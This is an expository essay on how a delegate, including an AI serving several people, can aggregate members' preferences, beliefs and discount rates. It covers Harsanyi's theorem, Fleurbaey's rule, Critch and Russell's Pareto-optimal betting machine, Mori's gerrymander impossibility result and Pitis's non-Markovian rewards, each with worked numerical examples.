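A guardian looking after either child would choose the risky medicine, so ex ante Pareto favours it. But suppose Teresa would sacrifice a little total utility for equality. If she knew whether Adam or Bill would be lucky, she would choose the equal medicine for the other's sake. She therefore knows what she would choose with full information, even though she doesn't have it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle of full information says that if she would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, she should rank them that way now. It therefore requires her to choose the equal medicine.

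Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give the guardians' agreement little weight because it depends on ignorance. Suppose Teresa knew that the risky medicine would favour Adam, while Bill's guardian still thought the chances were even. She couldn't justify the medicine to Bill by pointing out that his guardian had wanted it. In the original case, she doesn't know which child will be lucky, but she knows that fully informed guardians would disagree.

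The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force faced a similar choice in 2009. It recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But without routine screening, more of these women would die early.

The argument doesn't apply when only one person's interests are at stake. With Adam as the only patient, Teresa would prefer the risky medicine if she knew he would be lucky and the equal medicine if she knew he wouldn't. The principle doesn't settle which she should choose, so she can defer to his guardian. The same is true if both children are certain to share a fate.

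The principle of full information is also compatible with Harsanyi's theorem. A utilitarian prefers the risky medicine in both states, because the children's total is 1.65 rather than 1.6, and so prefers it before knowing which state holds. The conflict arises only if Teresa already thinks that 0.8 for both children is better than 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. A defender of Harsanyi can argue instead that because both guardians reasonably want the gamble, equality can't justify giving each child worse prospects. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that people don't trade gains and losses between separate lives as one person does within a single life. Neither side can settle this disagreement about distribution by appealing to rationality alone.

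### Fleurbaey's rule

If Teresa is right, a group needs a rule that overrides some unanimous preferences between gambles but respects others. Fleurbaey (2009) proposes one in *Assessing risky social situations*. For each possible outcome, the group finds the equally distributed equivalent, the level of utility that would be just as good for the group as that outcome if every member had it. The group then ranks gambles by the average of these levels.

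The equal level of utility that a group considers as good as its actual distribution depends on how much the group dislikes inequality. One formula averages the square roots of the members' utilities and squares the result. If Ana has 40 and Ben has 10, the average of the square roots is about 4.74, so the equivalent equal level is 22.5. The group would accept a drop in average utility from 25 to 22.5 to make Ana and Ben equal.

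| Option | Possible utilities for Ana and Ben | Each member's average | Group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss between ten units of nature and ten of knowledge | 40 and 10, or 10 and 40 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 4.8 units of each value for certain | 24 and 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Toss between ten units of each value and nothing | 50 and 50, or 0 and 0 | 25 | 25 |

Ana and Ben both prefer the toss between nature and knowledge to the certain 4.8 units of each, but the group prefers the certain amount. The group accepts the toss between ten units of each value and nothing, because Ana and Ben win or lose together. A group that averaged the sum of the square roots would refuse this toss too, although both members want it and it can't create inequality.

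Fleurbaey derives his rule from three conditions:

- If the group would prefer the result of one option to the result of another in every possible state of the world, it prefers that option.
- If all members are certain to fare equally well under both options, the group follows their unanimous preference.
- If neither option involves any risk, the group again follows their unanimous preference.

Together with continuity, these conditions imply that the group maximises the average of its equally distributed equivalent. The group then satisfies the four axioms, so by Harsanyi's theorem it violates Pareto indifference unless this equivalent is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

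Equal chances and equal outcomes can now conflict. A group that multiplies its members' average utilities prefers the toss between nature and knowledge, because 25 × 25 is more than 24 × 24. Under Fleurbaey's rule, the group prefers the certain 4.8 units of each. He argues that rules based on equal prospects can give strange verdicts. Suppose climate change will either help people near the poles and harm people near the equator, or do the reverse, and nobody knows which. Everyone's prospects might be as good as before, so under these rules the change is harmless, even if either result would be a catastrophe under the same rules.

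Teresa can still value fair chances if she treats having had a fair chance as part of each child's outcome. But the two kinds of rule are difficult to combine directly. *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2011) compares Fleurbaey's rule with rules that transform each person's expected utility before adding. It uses Harsanyi's impartial observer, who might turn out to be anyone. With at least three people and some mild conditions, only a utilitarian observer fits both kinds of rule.

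### When only one member takes the risk

Fleurbaey's rule has an awkward consequence for gambles that affect only some members. Suppose Ana and Ben can each have a utility of 20 for certain. Two other options depend on a coin toss.

| Option | Ana and Ben, if heads | Ana and Ben, if tails | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 20 |
| Ana gambles alone | 41 and 20 | 1 and 20 | 21 and 20 |
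| Both gamble together | 29.8 and 29.8 | 9.8 and 9.8 | 19.8 and 19.8 |

Ana wants to gamble alone, and Ben loses nothing if she does, so it seems the group should prefer her gamble to safety. It should also prefer safety to gambling together, because both members do. By transitivity, it should then prefer Ana's gamble to gambling together. But with the square-root version of the rule, gambling together scores higher whether the coin lands heads (29.8 against 29.6) or tails (9.8 against 7.5). So the group can't let Ana gamble alone without violating one of the other conditions.

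Under Fleurbaey's rule, she may not take the gamble, because it scores only 18.5 on average and safety scores 20. Ben's presence has changed the decision, although he has nothing at stake. The problem would remain even after his death if the group still counted the utilities of past members, because people who died long ago could then affect which risks the living may take.

We could instead require the group to follow members who share the same risk equally, as long as everyone else faces no risk and is unaffected. Fleurbaey proves that this condition, combined with his requirement about results in every state, implies the weighted sum again. He finds it harder to reject than the full Pareto condition, since the risk-takers all win or lose together. This is a better defence of Harsanyi's conclusion than requiring unanimity always to bind, because it doesn't assume from the start that the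 group must accept the toss between nature and knowledge.

### Whether a delegate may overrule its members

Teresa is a stranger using her own resources, and the patients are children. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that if Adam and Bill had each appointed her to serve their expected interests, she might have good reason to do what they both prefer. A delegate for Ana and Ben has been appointed in this way. If it refuses the toss between nature and knowledge, it has to explain to both of them why it chose something neither wanted.

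Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give two reasons why Teresa may overrule even adults. The adults' preferences are imperfectly informed, and autonomy gives people a say only over choices they have a right to make, which don't include how Teresa uses her own medicine. The first reason is weak when the delegate knows no more than the members do. Ana and Ben, for example, already know that one of them will lose the toss, and they still want it. The second reason fails for a delegate that trades the community's own nature and knowledge.

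A delegate might still have a duty to protect whoever does worst. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think members of the Task Force had such a duty, because public officials must distribute health justly as well as serve each woman's prospects. A community could write a similar duty into its delegate's instructions. If it didn't, a delegate who protected the worst off anyway would impose its own view of equality on members who had unanimously asked for something else.

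The argument from equality is weaker still when members' utilities concern the world instead of their own lives. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve count only self-interest in Adam's and Bill's utilities. If the donor's coin toss brings ten units of nature, Ben scores 10, but he hasn't lost his sight. He lives in the same community as Ana and is less pleased with the result. We normally help the worst off because their lives are going badly, and a low value of N + 4K doesn't show that Ben's life is going badly. He might complain that the community keeps neglecting what he cares about, but that is a complaint about his influence, which the community can address through his weight.

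Fleurbaey's rule also requires the delegate to know whose values are better satisfied overall, while a weighted sum requires only a comparison of gains. Suppose we write Ben's utility as N + 4K + 30. His preferences are the same, and a weighted sum ranks every option as before, but ten units of nature now give Ana and Ben 40 each, so the inequality disappears. Comparing overall levels has a fairly clear meaning for eyesight, but a much less clear one for Ana's love of forests and Ben's love of archives.

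### When members disagree about the facts

So far, everyone has used the same probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem requires this, but members of a real community will often disagree about how likely things are.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to dying. If each is 85 percent sure that he will win, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 from fighting, so both prefer the duel. They can't both be right about their chances. They agree because their opposite beliefs offset their opposite interests, and Gilboa and colleagues see no reason for society to endorse the result. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

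An outsider could exploit Ana and Ben's community if unanimous agreement always bound it. Suppose that under a contract, the community gives up two units of knowledge for one of nature if next year is wet, and two units of nature for one of knowledge if it is dry. Ana's utility rises by 2 in a wet year and falls by 7 in a dry one, while Ben's does the reverse. If Ana is 90 percent sure of a wet year and Ben is 90 percent sure of a dry one, each expects to gain 1.1. Both want to sign, although their combined utility will fall by 5 whatever the weather. If they agreed on the probabilities, at least one of them would refuse, because each needs to be more than 7/9 sure of the weather that benefits them.

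Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem breaks down when members differ in both their beliefs and their utilities. A group with one set of probabilities and one utility function then generally can't follow every unanimous preference unless it adopts a single member's preferences. For example, suppose the delegate values each offer by adding Ana's and Ben's expected utilities, each with a weight of 1. A unit of nature delivered only in a wet year is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, while one delivered only in a dry year is worth 1.3. The delegate therefore seems to think a wet year is almost three times as likely as a dry one. For a unit of knowledge, the two values are reversed, so the delegate seems to think a dry year is almost three times as likely as a wet one. No single probability fits both pairs of values, and the contradiction disappears only if Ana or Ben has a weight of zero.

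### A machine that settles bets

A delegate can follow its members' unanimous preferences if it gives up having a single set of beliefs. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what it must do instead by studying a machine that serves several people, called principals, and makes a series of decisions as it observes the world. Its policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, where each principal judges policies by their own beliefs.

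In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each assigns a utility of 30 to the whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

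A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy of giving a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob. Suppose it gives Alice a weight of r and Bob a weight of 1 − r, and maximises the weighted sum after seeing the cake. Whatever the colour, giving everything to Alice scores 30r, splitting the cake scores 20, and giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Alice if r is higher, and gives it all to Bob if r is lower. At exactly 2/3, it is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, and at exactly 1/3, it is indifferent between splitting it and giving it all to Bob.

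Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the machine always chooses the action that maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂.

P₁ is the probability that the first principal's original beliefs gave to what the machine has since observed, given what the machine did. E₁ is the utility that principal would now expect from the action, after updating on those observations. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second principal. The machine therefore judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and gives more weight to principals whose predictions come true.

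If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving the cake to Alice then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. A smaller disagreement might not change the decision. If Alice were only 60 percent sure of red and Bob 60 percent sure of green, the robot would split the cake, because 0.6 × 30 = 18 is less than 20.

The proof treats the starting weights as the probabilities in an imaginary coin toss that decides whether Alice's or Bob's view of the world is correct, and whose utility the machine should serve. The Pareto-optimal policies are those that do best in this imaginary situation. As the machine makes observations, it updates the probability that each view is correct, which multiplies each principal's weight by how probable that principal considered the observations. If the principals share the same beliefs,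 both weights are multiplied by the same number, so their ratio never changes and Harsanyi's weighted sum is a special case of this result.

Critch (2017) had already derived the same shift in priorities in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the rule and examined its behavior in a simple environment.

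### What the bets do to the exchange rate

A delegate that follows Critch and Russell's rule has no fixed exchange rate, even if its members' own rates never change. Suppose Ana thinks every year has a 60 percent chance of being wet, Ben thinks 40 percent, and neither changes their mind, whatever the weather. They start with equal weights. Each wet year multiplies Ana's weight by 0.6 and Ben's by 0.4, so the ratio of her weight to his grows by half.

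| Wet years in a row | Ana's weight divided by Ben's | Knowledge the group would give up for one unit of nature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 57.67 | 3.76 |

After ten wet years, the group's rate is almost the same as Ana's. A dry year would reverse the effect of one wet year, but if Ana's beliefs are consistently more accurate, Ben's influence will keep shrinking. His values lose influence because he was wrong about rain, even though the delegate learns nothing from the weather about how much nature or knowledge matters.

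He agreed to this arrangement in advance because he expected the weather to favour him, but his agreement may have been spurious. In the cake example, the bet gives Alice and Bob a total utility of 30 whatever the cake's colour, while splitting the cake gives them 40. If they agreed on the probability of a red cake, they couldn't both prefer the bet.

Critch doesn't recommend the rule as a moral ideal. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he warned that a principal with inaccurate beliefs would lose a small bet at every step and might be badly harmed by a plan that looked attractive at the start. He sees a trade-off between fairness and cooperation. For example, if Alice could get a utility of 25 without sharing a robot, she would refuse to join Bob for half a cake but might join him for a bet that she values at 27. Critch and Russell hope that machines attractive to several owners could keep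 countries from racing to build separate ones. They also note that the principals must remain willing to honour the contract after its bets are settled. The loser would have a reason to back out.

The result also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Ben might become less confident of a dry year after learning how confident Ana is of a wet one. Critch told Filan that in his experience, when people seem to disagree persistently, a longer conversation always reveals some confusion, miscommunication or difference in information. He suggests finding ways for the principals to share what they know, which would leave them fewer disagreements to bet on.

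### Separating beliefs from values

Another remedy is to restrict the Pareto condition to gambles on which the members share the same probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues prove that this restricted condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. The two sets of weights can differ, so Ben could have a large say about values and a small one about the weather. But people can agree on a probability by accident. Suppose an archive is buried at one of three equally likely sites. Ana knows that it isn't at the first and Ben knows that it isn't at the third, so each gives the second site an even chance, although together they could work out that it must be there. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, therefore restrict the condition further, to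 sequences of gambles on which even people with very different beliefs come to assign almost the same probabilities. A bet on whether a distant decimal digit of next year's rainfall is odd or even is roughly such a gamble. Their condition makes the group's utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities but lets the group settle its beliefs separately.

A delegate that separates beliefs from values in this way can keep a fixed exchange rate between nature and knowledge. With equal weights, the group's rate stays at 1, whoever predicted the weather correctly. After a wet year, the delegate may revise how much nature it expects a forest deal to produce, but not how much knowledge a unit of nature is worth. It also refuses the weather contract, because one unit of either good isn't worth two of the other.

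This delegate sometimes overrides its members' unanimous wishes, as Fleurbaey's rule does, but with better justification. If Ana and Ben both want the weather contract, at least one of them must have the odds wrong, and the delegate can know this without knowing which. They could both want the toss between nature and knowledge without either being mistaken. The delegate should probably explain this before refusing the contract, since they may want to compare their evidence. If they still disagree, they can bet their own money on the weather without changing the community's exchange rate.

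## An AI delegate that acts on the weighted sum

Some writers on AI think a delegate has no acceptable alternative to the weighted sum. In a 2013 post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen considers an AI that must act for all of humanity. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Mennen defends scaling everyone's utilities and adding them up, an idea many people dislike, on the grounds that any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that every person thinks is worse than an available alternative.

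The argument has three premises:

- Every person has expected-utility preferences, and so does the AI.
- If every person prefers one option to another, the AI does too.
- There are two options such that every person prefers one to the other.

The second premise is weak Pareto, and the third is the condition of minimum agreement that De Meyer and Mongin use. Mennen shows that the two premises together imply Harsanyi's own condition, Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI prefers B. By the third premise, there are options C and D such that everyone prefers C to D. We mix a small chance of C into A and the same small chance of D into B. Everyone now prefers the first mixture. But if the chance is small enough, the AI still prefers the second, which violates weak Pareto.

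The delegate that valued ten units of each good at 200 instead of 150 makes this mistake. Ana and Ben are indifferent between a coin toss for nature or knowledge and a coin toss for both or nothing, but the delegate values the first toss at 75 and the second at 100. Suppose the first toss has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by ten units of each good, and the second has a 1 percent chance of being replaced by nothing. Ana and Ben each value the first at 25.25 and the second at 24.75. The delegate values them at 76.25 and 99, so it picks the second, which both members think is worse.

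### Objections to the argument

One commenter on the post objects that mathematics can't force anyone to accept a conclusion they dislike. The right response is to ask which premise they reject. Mennen defends the premises only briefly, saying that the first is a widely accepted requirement of rationality, that denying the second would be ridiculous, and that the third is true whenever people's utility functions are linearly independent, as almost all finite sets of functions are. The defence of the first premise doesn't address Diamond's reason for exempting groups from the independence axiom. Linear independence is also less common than Mennen suggests, because a community can have more members than values. Ana's, Ben's and Cara's utilities are not linearly independent, but they still satisfy the third premise because all three people want more of both goods.

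Another commenter asks how likely the bad choice is and how much harm it would do. Nascimento's result implies that an AI that stays close to a weighted sum can go only slightly against its members' shared view, so these are fair questions. The reply in the thread is that anyone who found such a flaw would want to add a rule that the AI must choose whatever is best for everyone. But adding only that rule would leave the AI without expected-utility preferences.

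The same exchange discusses the utility monster, someone who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else and so would receive nearly all of them. Mennen proposes multiplying the monster's utility by a small number. This works only if one has already decided how much the monster should count, and the theorem doesn't settle that.

After a commenter pointed out a missing assumption, Mennen added that the group's members and their preferences must stay fixed. Suppose the delegate gives every current member a weight of 1, and Ana recruits two people who share her utility function. The group's utility becomes 13N + 7K, and its exchange rate rises from 1 to about 1.86, so Ana has an incentive to recruit. The delegate would also have an incentive to change members' preferences. If nature took fewer resources to provide than knowledge, the delegate could raise the total by persuading Ben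 to care more about nature. Fixing both the members and their preferences removes these incentives, but people who join or are born later then have no weight unless someone on the original list cares about them.

Other replies point out that people don't have expected-utility preferences. One response in the thread treats people as having underlying preferences of this kind but following them imperfectly when they make decisions. Another lets the AI work out what people would want after reflection, and Harsanyi was also willing to rely on preferences of that sort. Either way, the delegate has to decide which of Ana's choices were mistakes. If it decides that her caution about gambles was a mistake, the group's exchange rate changes, even though the delegate has learned nothing new about how she values nature and knowledge.

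In a further reply, a commenter asks about parliamentary models, in which representatives of different people or moral views bargain and vote. Others tentatively answer that a parliament probably violates the first premise, because the group's choices won't satisfy the four axioms even if every representative's do, but nobody in the thread has a precise enough model to prove it. Peitler and Schlag's later result confirms the answer for parliaments that reach the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky bargain. Someone who favours a parliament therefore has to defend giving up the axioms for the group, as Diamond did.

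### When a member would do better alone

All of this assumes that Ana and Ben already have a delegate, but they may not want one. Suppose each controls five units of resources, and each unit buys one unit of either nature or knowledge. Acting alone, Ana would buy five units of nature and Ben would buy five of knowledge. Since both care about the community's totals, each would get a utility of 25.

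Suppose they give their resources to a delegate that values a unit of nature at 2.125 units of knowledge, the mean of their own rates. A unit of nature costs the same as a unit of knowledge, so the delegate spends everything on nature.

| Arrangement | Nature | Knowledge | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Delegate with a rate of 2.125 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Delegate with a rate of 0.47 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

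Ben would do better to leave, but at a rate of 0.47, Ana would. This doesn't violate any Pareto condition, because the members disagree about which outcome is better.

In this example, no delegate could get both Ana and Ben more than 25. But the problem remains when both could gain. Suppose that pooling their resources gets them a discount, so they can buy twelve units. Six of each kind would give Ana and Ben 30 each. A delegate with a rate of 2.125 would instead buy twelve units of nature, leaving Ana with 48 and Ben with 12. A delegate could choose the even split only if its rate were exactly 1, but it would then rank every mix equally and have no reason to choose one that keeps both members in the group.

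A delegate might add a guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than they would be alone, but this guarantee conflicts with the theorem's premises. With the same rate of 2.125, the delegate would buy as much nature as it could while keeping Ben at 25, which is about 7.67 units of nature and 4.33 of knowledge. Ana would get 35. This delegate prefers that mix to both twelve units of nature and twelve of knowledge. Ana and Ben are both indifferent between the mix and the same lottery over those two extremes, so under Pareto indifference the delegate must be indifferent too. But under the four axioms, no lottery is better than the better of its two prizes, so the delegate can't prefer the mix to both extremes.

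A commenter on Mennen's post gives a starker example. One agent gets a utility of 1 if 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise. Another cares about staples in the same way. Without an AI they would fight, and each would have a 30 percent chance of winning. An AI that was certain to make paperclips would leave the second agent worse off than fighting, and one that was certain to make staples would leave the first worse off. A coin toss gives each a 50 percent chance, so both prefer it to fighting. But a weighted sum never ranks the toss above both certain outcomes. If the weights differ at all, the AI makes what the agent with the larger weight wants.

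Some commenters reject the guarantee that nobody will lose. One gives the example of a kidnapper who would be worse off if his captive went free, and doubts that an AI should protect him from that loss. Another doesn't mind if an AI fails to satisfy agents who want to fight each other for the universe, and expects that people who had time to reflect would be easier to reconcile. The commenter who raised the problem answers that the guarantee is meant to secure cooperation, because people who expect to lose will try to shut the project down. The guarantee does protect whatever people could get without the delegate, including what they could take by force, but a delegate that needs its members' consent has to offer them something better than leaving.

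One proposed solution is for the two agents to toss a fair coin before building the AI, to decide whose utility function it will have. The finished AI then satisfies the axioms. A critic in the thread objects that the agents have found the whole compromise themselves, and that the AI doesn't embody their joint preferences. Also, once the toss is over, the loser expects nothing from the AI but would have had a 30 percent chance in a fight, so the agreement lasts only if the loser can't back out.

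### Weights that keep everyone in

Choosing the weights carefully can sometimes satisfy the guarantee without giving up the axioms. This works when each additional unit of one good requires giving up more of the other than the one before. Suppose that by pooling their resources, Ana and Ben can get any amounts of nature and knowledge whose squares sum to at most 100. Alone, they would still get 25 each.

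| Group's rate | Nature | Knowledge | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| 2.125 | 9.05 | 4.26 | 40.5 | 26.1 |
| 3 | 9.49 | 3.16 | 41.1 | 22.1 |

Even at the rate of 2.125, Ben is now better off than he would be alone, because the last few units of nature are too expensive and the delegate buys some knowledge instead. Both members gain when the rate is between about 0.43 and 2.32, which corresponds to a weight for Ana between about a fifth of Ben's and about five times his. In the earlier examples, nature and knowledge traded one for one however much the delegate bought, so a small change in the weights could switch the delegate from buying only one to buying only the other.

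The weights that satisfy the guarantee depend on what members could do without the delegate. If Ben's prospects alone improved from 25 to 30, the highest rate he would accept would fall from 2.32 to about 1.56. He would gain influence although nobody's values had changed. If the delegate adjusted the weights every time someone's prospects changed, its choices over time would no longer fit a single weighted sum. It could instead choose the weights once, based on all the deals it expects to make, and promise members that they will gain from the whole plan. If it promised them a gain from each deal separately, it would again have to reject the forest and telescope deals, which benefit both members only as a pair.

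### Delegates of delegates

In a large community, one delegate might not deal with every member directly. Neighbourhoods could have their own delegates, which report to a delegate for the whole community. How the community is divided can then change the result.

Suppose Dee joins Ana and Ben and is indifferent to both nature and knowledge. If she shares a local delegate with Ana, strong Pareto requires it to adopt Ana's preferences, since Dee never objects. The central delegate then counts those preferences twice, once for each person in the subgroup. With equal weights on the original utilities, the results are:

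| Subgroups | Preferences the central delegate counts | Group's utility | Group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ana's, Ben's and Dee's | 5N + 5K | 1 |
| Ana with Dee | Ana's twice, Ben's once | 9N + 6K | 1.5 |
| Ben with Dee | Ana's once, Ben's twice | 6N + 9K | 0.67 |

Whoever draws the boundaries can decide which member Dee's vote helps.

In *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, Mori (2026) asks whether a better rule could prevent this. The rule must take any list of members' expected-utility preferences and produce expected-utility preferences for the group. It must also satisfy representative consistency, a condition Chambers introduced in 2008. Suppose we divide the members into subgroups, apply the rule within each one, give every member their subgroup's resulting preferences, and apply the rule again. The result must be the same as applying the rule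 directly to the members' original preferences.

With at least three possible outcomes, no rule satisfies both this condition and strong Pareto, as Dee's case shows. Let R be the preferences that the rule gives Ana and Ben together. If Ana and Ben form a subgroup, the central delegate receives R twice plus Dee's indifference, so the result is R. If Ana and Dee form a subgroup instead, the central delegate receives Ana's preferences twice and Ben's once. Putting one of the people with Ana's preferences in a subgroup with Ben then changes the list to R, R and Ana's preferences, and the result must still be R. But Ana likes some deals that someone with preferences R is indifferent to. Strong Pareto requires the group to accept those deals, while a group with preferences R would be indifferent to them.

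Mori's main theorem replaces strong Pareto with weak Pareto, anonymity and neutrality. Anonymity means that swapping preferences between members doesn't change the group's preferences. Neutrality means the rule doesn't favour any outcome, so if two outcomes swap places in everyone's preferences, they also swap places in the group's.

No rule satisfies these three requirements and representative consistency when there are at least three outcomes. The proof starts with three people, Dana, Eli and Fay, and three projects.

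| | Forest | Archive | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Eli | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Fay | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If we rename the forest "archive", the archive "museum" and the museum "forest", Dana's preferences become Fay's, Fay's become Eli's and Eli's become Dana's. The list as a whole hasn't changed, so by anonymity and neutrality the group must be indifferent between the three projects. The proof then regroups people until this leads to a contradiction.

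1. Put Eli and Fay in a subgroup. By a version of Harsanyi's theorem that needs only weak Pareto, the subgroup's utility is a weighted sum of theirs, and the whole group's is a weighted sum of Dana's and the subgroup's. The whole group can be indifferent between all three projects only if Eli and Fay have equal weights. Their subgroup's utilities are then −1, 0 and 1, exactly the reverse of Dana's. So a group with one person like Dana and two people who want the reverse is indifferent between the projects.
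2. In that group, put the person like Dana in a subgroup with one of the two opponents. By symmetry, this subgroup is indifferent between the forest and the museum. The remaining opponent prefers the museum, yet the whole group is indifferent, so the opponent's weight must be zero. The subgroup must then be indifferent between all three projects.
3. Now take a new group with Eli, someone with the reverse of Eli's preferences, and someone with the reverse of Dana's. If the first two form a subgroup, it is indifferent between the projects for the same reason as in step 2, and so is the whole group.
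4. If the last two form a subgroup instead, it has Fay's preferences. This is step 1 with the archive and the museum swapped. By representative consistency, a group with one person like Eli and two like Fay must therefore be indifferent between the projects too. But Eli and Fay both prefer the museum to the forest, so this violates weak Pareto.

Mori also proves a version for plain rankings without lotteries. It requires at least four outcomes and infinitely many possible members. If we drop one of the requirements, some rules satisfy the rest, but they are unattractive. Without anonymity, for example, the group could always follow whichever member ranks highest in a fixed hierarchy.

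The theorem applies to delegates that pass on only preferences, which don't show how much anything matters to the people in a subgroup. If the local delegates report total utilities in agreed units, the problem disappears. Dee adds nothing to Ana's 4N + K, so the central delegate gets 5N + 5K however the members are divided. Mori notes that Blackorby and Donaldson used a similar consistency condition in 1984 to derive several utilitarian rules for comparable utilities. A community with several layers of delegates therefore has an extra reason to agree on utility scales in advance.

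### Members who discount the future differently

Members may also disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose Ana counts each year 1 percent less than the one before, and Ben counts it 3 percent less. Even if they have equal weights today, Ana has more influence over a decision about the distant future. After a century, her discount factor is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and Ben's is 0.97^100, or about 0.048, so hers is about 7.7 times his.

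| Years from now | Ana's weight divided by Ben's | Rate the group plans to use that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| 50 | 2.77 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 7.70 | 2.72 |

As under Critch and Russell's rule, Ben's influence shrinks because the delegate keeps multiplying the weights by unequal numbers, but here this happens even if nobody is wrong about anything.

Resetting the weights to 1 every year would miss deals that both members want, though it might seem fairer. Suppose the community could give up one unit of nature for one of knowledge today, and ten units of knowledge for ten of nature in a century. Ana loses 3 now and gains 30 in a century, which is worth about 11 to her today. Ben gains 3 now and loses 30 in a century, which is equivalent to a loss of about 1.4 to him today. Both therefore gain from the two trades together. But a delegate that weights them equally in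 every year would find no net benefit in either trade, because Ana's and Ben's gains and losses cancel out within each year.

The delegate also has to stick to its plan. A delegate that started over with equal weights in a hundred years would give up at most 1 unit of knowledge for a unit of nature, while the original plan allowed for up to 2.72.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) studies this problem in reinforcement learning, where an AI agent learns to maximise a discounted total of rewards. Pitis adds to Harsanyi's premises the requirement that the members' and the group's preferences be dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. Pitis also requires, as technical conditions, that the aggregation rule work for any set of members' preferences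 and give every member some influence.

Pitis proves that a group preference can't meet all these conditions if it ignores the past. This is because there are pairs of plans where Ana is indifferent but Ben isn't. Only Ben's preferences affect the group's choice between those plans, so the group has to discount the future at his rate. For other pairs, Ben is indifferent but Ana isn't, so the group has to discount at her rate. It can't do both unless their rates are the same.

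A smaller example is one person who values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces its value by a tenth.

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day. But tomorrow the person faces the same table and again decides to play for just one more day. They keep putting off work and end up with the worst plan of the four.

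The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor at every step. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the person works as planned.

An AI agent's reward for an action must therefore depend on what has happened before, as well as on the current situation and the action. In reinforcement learning, such a reward is called non-Markovian. Pitis shows that the agent needs only one extra number for each objective, not a complete record of the past. For Ana and Ben, whose discount rates are constant, tracking the elapsed time would be enough, since the ratio of their weights depends only on how many years have passed.

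A community may not want this kind of consistency, because it lets the people who set the delegate's weights decide how it will act a century later, when the members may all be different. Pitis argues that the living shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences, and suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent mixes the weights it has carried forward with new ones at every step.

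To test this, Pitis supposes that the person in the example gradually comes to enjoy play only as an occasional treat. If the carried-over weights make up 98 percent of the mix at every step, the agent plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's preferences, this is worth 3.198, only slightly less than the 3.200 from strict consistency, under which the agent would never adopt the new taste. If the agent uses only fresh weights, it plays for five days before settling into the same pattern, and the value falls to 2.635. A delegate for Ana and Ben could similarly let its weights drift back towards equality, but it would miss some trades between the present and the distant future.

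### What current AI systems do

Recent work on representing groups mostly combines people's views in other ways. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works on AI models meant to reflect human disagreement. It distinguishes the goals of covering the range of views people hold, answering faithfully from a chosen perspective, and giving each answer as often as people in some population do. A common method for the last goal is to take a weighted mixture of the answers different groups would give.

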